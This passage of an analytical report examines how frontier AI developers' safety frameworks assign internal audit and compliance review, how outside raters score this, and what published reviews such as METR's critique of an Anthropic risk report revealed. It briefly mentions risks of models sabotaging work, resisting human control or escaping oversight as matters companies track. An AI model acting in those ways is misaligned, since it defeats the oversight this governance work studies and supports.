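However, "subject to" could mean that auditors examine the framework every year, or only that they are allowed to, which is presumably true of almost everything else at Microsoft. The phrase doesn't specify how often they examine it or who receives the results. Microsoft's internal auditors have access to the board's Audit Committee, so their findings would probably go there, although a different committee oversaw AI as of 2024. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the auditors would check only that staff followed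 the framework or also whether the safeguards work.

The phrase is stronger evidence about 2025 than about 2026, because Microsoft has since revised the document. The new version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks Microsoft tracks, and applies to any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It still has a governance chapter, with a section on oversight and reporting channels.

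The 2026 version would give internal auditors a lot to examine. Microsoft rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical before it adds safeguards, and evaluates the model again afterwards. It says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. If a model's rating fell from high to medium just before a planned release, an auditor could ask whether the second evaluation was as demanding as the first, and whether anyone had argued for the higher rating.

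Microsoft also says that the experts who decide whether to involve outside evaluators are "independent from the model development team". That doesn't make them internal auditors, because they could still report to the same executives as the developers.

In its framework, also from 2025, G42 promises independent internal audits of compliance. In its press release, G42 says that it "will conduct internal governance audits and engage in annual external reviews". G42's commitment is a little more specific than Microsoft's, because G42 promises that audits will take place and that they will cover compliance. But "annual" applies only to the external reviews, so the internal audits could be less frequent. G42 doesn't say in the release who will carry out the internal audits or receive the findings.

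The most obvious recipient of the auditors' reports is G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, which is separate from the company's board of directors. The release names four members, all managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. G42 says on its website that the governance board oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response, so it would be a natural subject for an audit. If the auditors report only to the governance board, they are doing second-line work, whatever G42 calls it. If they report to G42's directors, the arrangement could well be internal audit in the full sense.

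G42 planned to set up its governance structures in the first six months of a three-phase rollout, so its promise of internal audits is not evidence that any took place in 2025.

### Anthropic promises reviews but doesn't name its auditors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest found for this comparison, took effect on July 8. It lists eight governance measures, three of which concern who checks compliance: a Responsible Scaling Officer, an internal review and a third-party review. None of the eight mentions internal audit.

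Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to appointing one in the first version of the policy, in 2023, and kept that commitment in later versions. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy.

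Stelling and colleagues found that no other developer described a comparable role in detail. But the role is close to the opposite of a chief audit executive's, because the officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. An auditor would have to examine that decision, and the officer can't do so independently after helping to make it.

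Anthropic partly recognises this conflict. Staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. These protections are useful, but like SB 53's reporting channel, they don't give the board assurance.

Anthropic commits to internal review in a single sentence: "We will regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy." Anthropic doesn't specify who conducts the review, how often, or who sees the results. Internal auditors, the policy team or the officer's own staff could do it. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to review its procedural compliance internally more often than the outside reviewers did. The new wording drops that comparison, so it is vaguer about timing, though "implementation"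 could cover more than procedure.

The omission of internal audit is more informative in Anthropic's policy than in OpenAI's short section on responsibilities, because Anthropic's list of governance measures is detailed enough to cover non-disparagement clauses in employees' contracts. Anthropic had also been recruiting for an Internal Audit team since January 2026, six months before version 3.4 of the policy. If that team had a formal role in checking the policy, the list would be the natural place to mention it. However, Anthropic says that it deals with legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and those could include a role for internal audit.

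Anthropic promises to hire a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The 2025 version of the policy made the same promise with the same limit. A reviewer could therefore report that Anthropic published a risk assessment on time, with every required heading, without judging whether the assessment's conclusions were right. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish this review or to send it to the board.

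Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026, gives a compliance reviewer more dates and documents to check but fewer firm limits on risk. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", so a reviewer couldn't call a missed goal a breach, although Anthropic says it will report any it misses. The policy now also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and lists in some detail what each report must contain.

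Anthropic also asks its own staff to review the substance of each Risk Report, looking for weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then share the report, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, the policy doesn't protect the reviewers from the managers whose work they criticise, or specify who chooses them.

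Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a Risk Report would receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly on the strength of its reasoning, any key claims they disagreed with and ways to reduce the risks. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. The policy sets no such conditions for the annual procedural review.

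But Anthropic has to arrange this kind of review in only two situations. One is when the Trust asks for it. The other is when a report covers a model that Anthropic considers capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

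Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it guarantees them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. An internal auditor outside that group couldn't fully check a report, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the group includes anyone from Internal Audit.

### Google DeepMind and xAI review themselves

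Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns review to internal councils. The February 2025 version says that when a model reaches an early-warning threshold, the response plan goes for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework.

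That review is the closest equivalent to internal audit in the framework, but the council approves the response plans, so it can't independently assess whether they were good. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has led the council, which suggests it is part of management. The 2025 framework doesn't require the council to send its findings to Alphabet's directors.

Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, was the latest when METR compiled its list. It adds coverage of harmful manipulation and of models that might resist human control. A governance body still has to approve the safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached a danger threshold. This is a substantive check, because the body must judge whether the argument is adequate, but it is part of the release decision. Alphabet's internal auditors could examine how the body reached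 its decision, but the framework doesn't assign them that task.

xAI promised in its August 2025 framework to review its own adherence regularly and to let employees report breaches anonymously. It didn't say who would do the review or who would receive it. Because the subject is adherence, the promise covers whether staff followed the framework and not whether the framework works.

In 2025 xAI was a private company and may have had no internal auditors to carry out the vague promise in its safety framework. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now has an audit committee that oversees both internal audit and AI risk. SpaceX could therefore assign the work to its internal auditors without changing the framework's wording, so an unchanged framework would be weak evidence that they weren't involved.

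### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises management

OpenAI has two frameworks, and neither mentions internal audit. The company uses its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, to define the most serious risks and decide what to do about them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers its legal duties in Europe and California.

Under the older framework, a Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation oversee the framework's "effective design, implementation, and adherence". For each covered release, the group reviews the test results, assesses the risk remaining after safeguards, and makes a recommendation. It can ask for more testing or stronger safeguards.

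The group oversees adherence and may well ask hard questions of the people who test the models, but it advises and challenges management from within management, which makes it a second-line body rather than an auditor. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The group sends its recommendations to leadership, which makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation.

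Even if the board appointed its members, the group would be badly placed to audit the framework. It approves the descriptions of how each risk could lead to harm, oversees the framework's design and takes part in every major release decision, so it would be checking its own work. OpenAI also says the group will try to keep the actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable for advisers who help the company release models safely, but an auditor shouldn't soften a finding because it would delay a launch.

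The framework also doesn't provide for the group to meet the board's Safety and Security Committee without executives present. If executives overruled the group's objection to a release, the group could therefore have to rely on those same executives to pass the objection on to the directors.

In the newer framework, OpenAI promises to assess at least once every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and whether it needs updating. The assessment is based on factors that the legal team considers, such as changes in the law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. It therefore concerns the adequacy of the document more than the quality of the work behind it. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the EU's Code of Practice, it will draw up a plan to fix the problem. OpenAI doesn't name an independent assessor, and it promises to give the results to the board only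 if they lead to a material update.

OpenAI describes much stronger checks for computer security in the same document. Outside auditors examine its security controls under SOC 2 Type II, a standard that requires them to test whether the controls worked over a period of time. Its security management system is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard that requires internal audits of that system. OpenAI thus lets outsiders test whether the controls that protect its models from theft work, but it makes no comparable promise about the process for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

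OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would revise the older framework to cover new safeguards during training. It describes automated monitoring in detail but doesn't mention internal audit.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" capability level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, announced that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and still referred readers to the 2025 update. A compliance reviewer would have to decide whether "we expect to" was a commitment, and the company's lawyers might reasonably say it wasn't. An internal auditor could tell the board that the expected update hadn't happened without having to call it a breach.

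### The other six frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found no role for internal audit in the 2025 frameworks of Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver or Cohere. Meta and Amazon do have internal auditors, and Nvidia, as a very large listed company, almost certainly does too. For these three, the finding suggests only that they didn't present internal audit as part of how they manage severe AI risks.

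Amazon and Meta rely on executives to review safety. Under Amazon's 2025 framework, evaluators report a model that has crossed a danger threshold to senior leaders, including the chief security officer and the head of the team that developed the model. Senior leaders also review whether the safeguards are adequate. At Meta, reviewers from different fields examine the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work. Both processes examine the risks or safeguards themselves to some extent, but the people who receive the findings are also responsible for releasing the models.

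Nvidia refers to separate risk management teams that can intervene in development schedules and product launches. These teams would be a strong second line if they used this power. But a team that can stop a launch takes part in running the business, so someone else would have to assess how well it used its authority.

Magic and Naver give their directors a more direct role. Magic, a small American developer of coding models, said in 2024 that a member of staff would report to its board every quarter on how the company was implementing its policy. This is a little like assurance, but the policy doesn't require that person to be independent of the engineers or the executives, so the report could simply be management's account of its own work.

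In the 2024 framework from Naver, the South Korean internet company, one group discusses risks from AI systems, a working group decides which of them to escalate, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The directors see only what the working group sends them, and the framework doesn't have anyone independent check the risks that the working group doesn't escalate. An internal auditor could do this by reading a sample of those cases.

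Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, focuses on more ordinary harms, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework mentions a role similar to a risk officer's but doesn't describe it in detail. Such an officer would normally belong to the second line.

### The commitments compared

The table gives the wording in each framework that comes closest to internal audit or compliance review. Quotation marks show a company's exact words. For Microsoft and Google DeepMind, the table uses the version that contains the relevant wording, although both companies have published later versions.

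| Company | Version | Commitment | Who checks | To whom they report | Procedure or effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "including independent internal audit" | Internal audit | Not specified | Not specified |
| G42 | 2025 | "internal governance audits" | Not specified | Not specified | Compliance |
| Anthropic, internal | 3.4, July 2026 | "an internal review of our implementation" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
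| Anthropic, external | 3.4, July 2026 | "a third-party review" | Outside reviewer, about once a year | Not specified | Procedure only |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Periodic review of how the company implements the framework | AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Implementation |
| xAI | August 2025 | Regular review of its own adherence | Not specified | Not specified | Procedure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | 2, April 2025 | "effective design, implementation, and adherence" | Safety Advisory Group, with the head of safety | OpenAI's leadership | Both, but as part of management |
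| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Not named | Not specified | Procedure |
| Amazon | 2025 | Review of safeguards before release | Senior leaders | Not specified | Partly effectiveness |
| Meta | 2025 | Review of remaining risk before release | Reviewers from several fields | Leadership team | Partly effectiveness |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Separate teams that can intervene in launches | Risk management teams | Not specified | Not specified |
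| Magic | 2024 | Quarterly report on implementation | A member of staff | Board of directors | Mostly procedure |
| Naver | 2024 | Escalation of serious risks | Working group | Board or its risk committee | Neither; it concerns individual risks |
| Cohere | 2025 | No internal audit role | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

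## How outside raters have scored internal audit

Outside raters have given most frontier AI developers zero for internal audit. They based these scores on published safety frameworks, so a zero means the company's framework gives no role to internal audit. The company may still have internal auditors.

The scores come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and from Stelling and colleagues, whose study applies SaferAI's criteria to more companies. The Future of Life Institute grades developers on a wider range of safety practices but does not grade internal audit separately.

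### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, grading companies out of 5. Its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reports that all of them were far from "strong AI risk management", a grade above 4. SaferAI based these first ratings on everything the companies had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models.

Stelling and colleagues, who treat the 2024 ratings as the first edition of their own work, have since narrowed the evidence they score to safety frameworks, for three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Some companies publish far more than others, which would give them an unfair advantage if other documents counted. Reports on models vary in detail, even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

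These are good reasons if the aim is to rate frameworks. But the narrower rule excludes audit committee charters, proxy statements and job advertisements, which contain most of the public evidence of internal audit at these companies.

The current method has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means it offers limited information, and 50% means it offers "decent information" with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

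Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the scale as running from no mention of a principle to exemplary implementation. That is accurate, but it means the scale starts with what a company wrote and ends with what it did, and a framework is poor evidence of what a company did.

The criterion for internal audit has the same problem. It is worded as a fact about the company, "The company has an internal audit function involved in AI governance", but raters are instructed to check whether the framework includes an entity that provides independent assurance, "typically an internal audit function", with the power to review risks and controls. A company could therefore get credit for a different independent body. A company whose internal auditors examine only the accounts should get zero, the same score as a company with no auditors.

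### The July 2025 scores and what they weigh

SaferAI released new ratings on July 17, 2025. Anthropic came first with 35% overall, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The detailed score sheet, on the Future of Life Institute's website, covers five companies and includes two audit criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
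| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit function involved in AI governance | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External auditors | 50% | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Audit overall | | 50% | 38% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

SaferAI's audit score averages a company's scores for internal audit and external auditors. Anthropic's 50% is the average of 25% and 75%. OpenAI's 38% and xAI's 25% come entirely from their scores for external auditors. A reader who saw only the combined score might conclude that OpenAI's framework gave internal audit some role, although SaferAI found none.

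Internal audit has very little effect on a company's overall rating. It makes up half of the audit score, audit makes up 20% of risk governance, and risk governance makes up 25% of the total:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.025

Internal audit therefore accounts for at most 2.5 percentage points of a company's rating. Anthropic scored 25% on internal audit, which contributed about 0.6 points to its 35% total. A perfect score would have raised that total to about 37%.

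SaferAI has 64 other things to measure, so its headline ratings, which the press usually reports, understandably contain almost no information about internal audit. For example, Meta's overall score rose from 14% to 22% between the two editions, according to MLex, but its score for internal audit was still zero.

### Twelve companies and two sets of figures

In a study first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers with published frameworks. On internal audit, Microsoft got 50%, Anthropic and G42 got 25% each, Google DeepMind and xAI got 10% each, and the other seven got zero.

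Those are the main figures in the paper's results, but three of the companies have higher scores in the full table in its appendix.

| Company | Internal audit, results | Internal audit, appendix | External audit, results | External audit, appendix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% (10% in one passage) | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
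| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | Not given | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | Not given | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | Not given | 10% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | Not given | 0% |

The lower internal audit scores are probably the ones to use, because they fit the governance totals in the results better. Microsoft's total for risk governance is 27% in the appendix and 24% in the results. Cutting its internal audit score from 75% to 50% would lower the appendix total by 2.5 points, which is most of the gap. One passage also puts the number of companies scoring zero on internal audit at nine but lists only seven.

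None of this changes the overall ratings much, but it matters more to anyone interested in internal audit, because 75% on this scale means "substantial detail" with only minor gaps. Microsoft's framework devotes a few words to internal audit, so even 50% seems generous.

The companies did better on external audit, though this criterion covers a wide range of checks. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of compliance and outside advice on its tests. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual review limited to procedure. OpenAI got credit for having outsiders validate its security controls and test its safeguards. Cohere scored 25%, partly for penetration tests, in which outsiders try to break into its systems.

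A high score for external audit doesn't show that an outside firm examines how the company decides to release models. It also doesn't compensate for missing internal audit, because the method averages the two. Microsoft gets most of its audit credit from internal audit, while OpenAI gets all of its credit from external audit.

The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so the 2025 scores may no longer be its view of any company.

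### What a zero means

Differences in the scores reflect what each company wrote in its safety framework, not whether it has internal auditors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all describe an internal audit function in documents for investors, but Alphabet scored 10% (using Google DeepMind's score), Amazon and Meta scored 0%, and Microsoft scored 50%.

Anthropic's 25% is misleading in the other direction, because it isn't evidence that Anthropic had internal audit in 2025. Stelling and colleagues awarded it for internal compliance reviews and for the independent validation that Anthropic expects of its security work, and they noted that Anthropic's policy doesn't specify an internal audit function. The first public sign of Anthropic's internal audit team is a job advertisement from eight months after that policy.

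Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar pattern across governance as a whole. Microsoft and Amazon, which have long-established corporate governance, scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper offers three possible explanations. Frontier AI may need different governance from other businesses, large companies may not have extended their existing governance to their safety frameworks or described it there, or companies may face different pressure to be specific. For internal audit, the second explanation seems the most likely. Amazon, for example, either hasn't given its internal auditors a role in its safety framework or hasn't written that role down.

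The score can't separate what a company's internal auditors do from what the company publishes about them. If Meta's internal auditors spent six months examining how the company tests its models for help with biological weapons, reported serious gaps to the directors, and published nothing, Meta's score would remain zero. If Meta instead copied Microsoft's phrase about independent internal audit into its framework and changed nothing else, its score for internal audit could rise to 50%, which would raise its overall rating by 1.25 points.

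The second case still matters, because under California's SB 53 a sentence in a framework can bind a company in a way that an unpublished audit doesn't. Stelling and colleagues make a related argument in defence of their method, saying that companies ought to document these practices publicly and that detailed commitments are meant to expose them to liability. By that standard, Meta deserves its zero even if its auditors are excellent, but the zero is then a judgement about Meta's accountability to the public, not a finding about its internal organisation.

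Changes in wording can also affect scores greatly. In July 2025 Google DeepMind got 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. After it replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function", Stelling and colleagues gave it 10%. The edit alone doesn't show that Google dissolved any of the councils.

Over the same period, xAI's score for external auditors fell from 50% to 10%. That drop reflects a more substantial change. xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain material. A score can therefore fall because a company has withdrawn a promise or merely because it has described its practices in less detail, and readers have to compare the two versions to find out which.

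The low positive scores are the hardest to interpret. Google DeepMind went from zero on internal audit in July 2025 to 10% in the later study, although its framework had become vaguer about who reviews what. xAI went from zero to 10% for promising to review its own adherence, without any independent auditor. Neither promise meets the criterion's description of independent assurance. A score of 10% probably means a rater found something faintly relevant, so it would be a mistake to count either company as having a little internal audit.

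G42's scores need a different caution, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times, and nothing suggests that they scored G42 unfairly. In one passage they give it only 10% for internal audit, because checking compliance isn't the same as checking whether risk controls work. But a framework would be expected to do well on criteria that its advisers know thoroughly. G42's 90% for external audit is good evidence of what the framework promises, but only weakly supports the conclusion that G42 is better audited than, say, Microsoft.

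### The authors' own doubts

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They cite xAI as an example of a company that didn't keep a documented commitment, since it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. They also say they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn a high score for external audit with auditors who lacked expertise or independence.

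The raters add that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish a company with good but undocumented practices from one with good documents and poor practices. This fairly describes the limits of their own ratings. An internal audit report could help directors tell the difference, but outsiders would learn what it found only if the company published it.

Stelling and colleagues also call their criteria aspirational. The criteria come from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are to be expected in a young industry. This excuse is weaker for internal audit than for most of the list, because companies have run internal audit teams for generations, whereas nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a new model will escape human control. Stelling and colleagues draw the same distinction,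 suggesting that the industry still has to invent methods for risk analysis but needs to adopt existing ones for governance.

For internal audit, though, the adoption problem may be narrower than they imply, because the large listed companies already have internal audit teams and would at most need to extend their work to AI safety.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged these grades and set no weights for the indicators within a domain.

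| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Internal audit isn't among the governance grade's four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether a company's legal structure has enforceable commitments that put safety before profit. Anthropic's B therefore doesn't reflect its internal audit team, and Z.ai's F doesn't mean that it lacks one. Z.ai's annual report, which Hong Kong's code covers, is much better evidence of whether it has an internal audit team.

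Internal audit falls under the safety frameworks domain, where risk governance is one of four indicators. For this domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, but its own panel did the grading.

Even there, internal audit can hardly affect a grade. If a reviewer weighted the four framework indicators equally and followed SaferAI's weights within risk governance, internal audit would account for a sixth of a quarter of a tenth of the overall grade, or about 0.4%. Reviewers may choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them considered internal audit.

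The written advice is more useful than the grades. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish "independent audit", an executive risk officer and clear authority over decisions. It says it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement. It advises Meta to establish "auditing mechanisms for the safety framework". It does not specify in either case whether the auditors should be internal or external.

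This advice suggests that the institute found no convincing evidence of independent auditors checking how Alphabet or Meta manages severe AI risks. It can't sensibly mean that the companies need to create internal audit functions, because both already have them. The advice is therefore some evidence that internal audit doesn't cover safety at either company. It is slightly better evidence than SaferAI's zeros, because the institute considered more than the frameworks and both companies answered its survey, but it is still an inference from what they disclosed.

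The advice to the other companies doesn't mention internal audit. The institute praises Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits and tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. SaferAI's method can't score a company that hasn't published these.

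SpaceX's audit committee charter, which covers both internal audit and AI, took effect eight days after the index stopped collecting evidence, so xAI's grades don't reflect it. OpenAI's advertisements for its new audit team also came after the cutoff, later in the summer.

### The survey and the companies' replies

The institute sent its survey on April 20, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. The survey could in principle supply information that public documents leave out, since a company can describe its internal auditors there without rewriting its framework.

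But almost half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies. The rest cover outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and "safety practices, frameworks, and teams". Only the last is an obvious place to mention internal audit. The newest edition asks about independence only for outside evaluators, including whether they have financial ties to the company or depend on it for business.

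The answers also come from the companies being graded. The institute says it can't independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It adds that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the grades as averaged expert assessments, not the results of an independent audit.

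Mistral, which came last in the index, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can add the safety controls they need. It argued that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on a handful of companies that decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

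This is a reasonable point about models, and the index may well undervalue it, but it has little bearing on internal audit. An outside researcher with Mistral's weights can test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but can't find out who approved its release or whether anyone at Mistral objected. Mistral keeps that information private, as other developers do.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". If so, companies may start to write about the practices that raters reward. Their frameworks would then be more informative, but a brief mention of internal audit would be weaker evidence that auditors had done any work, because companies would have a reason to include it either way.

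### How many independent ratings there are

SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute all found that internal audit rarely covers AI safety, but they used the same criteria, so these aren't three separate findings. The 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues continues SaferAI's work, and the institute consulted SaferAI's evidence. MLex attributed the July 2025 releases to two monitoring bodies, but the institute's website carries SaferAI's score sheet.

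The ratings also aren't independent of the frameworks. If Amazon's framework doesn't mention internal audit, a zero from SaferAI only confirms that other careful readers didn't find it either. The institute's panel adds a little more evidence, since its members made their own judgements and could draw on the survey and news reports.

Other raters work independently, but they don't measure internal audit, so their results aren't evidence about it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies' public disclosures with their promises to the US government. It credits Microsoft with internal red-teaming and with limiting access to its model weights, but not with a programme to detect insider threats, because Microsoft doesn't describe one for its AI services.

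AI Lab Watch, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's site, last updated in September 2025, scores companies more broadly on what they do to prevent catastrophe. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues, who gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since Meta's framework is more explicit than its other safety work would suggest. Neither score shows whether Meta's internal auditors have ever looked at its framework or its safety practices.

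## What published reviews, incidents and staff reports show about who checks

Finished reviews and incident accounts are better evidence of who checks safety than the written promises that raters score. Most of the reviews and accounts discussed here come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The people who found the problems were mainly company staff, outside evaluators, and at least one outsider with a tip. Neither company appears to have publicly credited internal audit with finding any of these problems.

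### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its scaling policy in October 2024, it disclosed four departures from the old one. Two were the late round of tests and the tests that lacked basic techniques. Staff had also changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, and hadn't explicitly designed the tests in one field to leave the safety margin the policy mentioned.

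Anthropic says "we reviewed how well we adhered to the framework" but doesn't name the reviewers. The policy's owners probably did the review, since it was part of rewriting the policy. Anthropic judged that all four departures from the framework posed minimal risk.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The people who missed the deadline may have helped decide that it was too tight, though the change may still have been sensible, since Anthropic says the three extra days produced better tests. Internal auditors would have reported the missed deadline to the board and left others to decide whether the rule was wrong.

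Since that October 2024 version, Anthropic has also promised in the policy to have an outside review of procedure roughly once a year. As of late May 2026, its public log of updates to the policy contained no results from such a review.

### Who reviews Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has disclosed more about who reviews its risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. The report names Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as internal reviewers, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and its Alignment Stress-Testing team the passages it had removed from the public version and asked both whether removing them was appropriate. In April 2026, Anthropic also showed the Alignment Stress-Testing team the redacted parts of a risk report on its Mythos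 Preview model.

In this review, people who understood the subject checked the substance. But the Stress-Testing team consists of Anthropic's own researchers, so its reviews are second-line work unless the team also reports to the board independently of management.

A review that METR published in May 2026 found a factual error. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

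Eleven of 16 employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers of "Unlikely" and one missing answer.

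METR had larger complaints about the survey's design. "Unlikely" covered every probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Employees also learned from the survey that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without signs of trouble. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

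METR's work was close to what a technically strong internal audit team might do, but METR had less access and a narrower scope. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees and reviewed only one section of the report. METR shared drafts with Anthropic before publishing the final version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review and, because the process was a pilot, to veto its publication. Anthropic used neither right, and METR wants to end the veto.

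Anthropic also gave METR an unpublished internal review of the February report. The miscount was still in the public version on April 27, so either the internal reviewers missed it or nobody acted on what they found.

### How other problems at Anthropic came to light

Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure in its next risk report, on August 14, 2026. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms.

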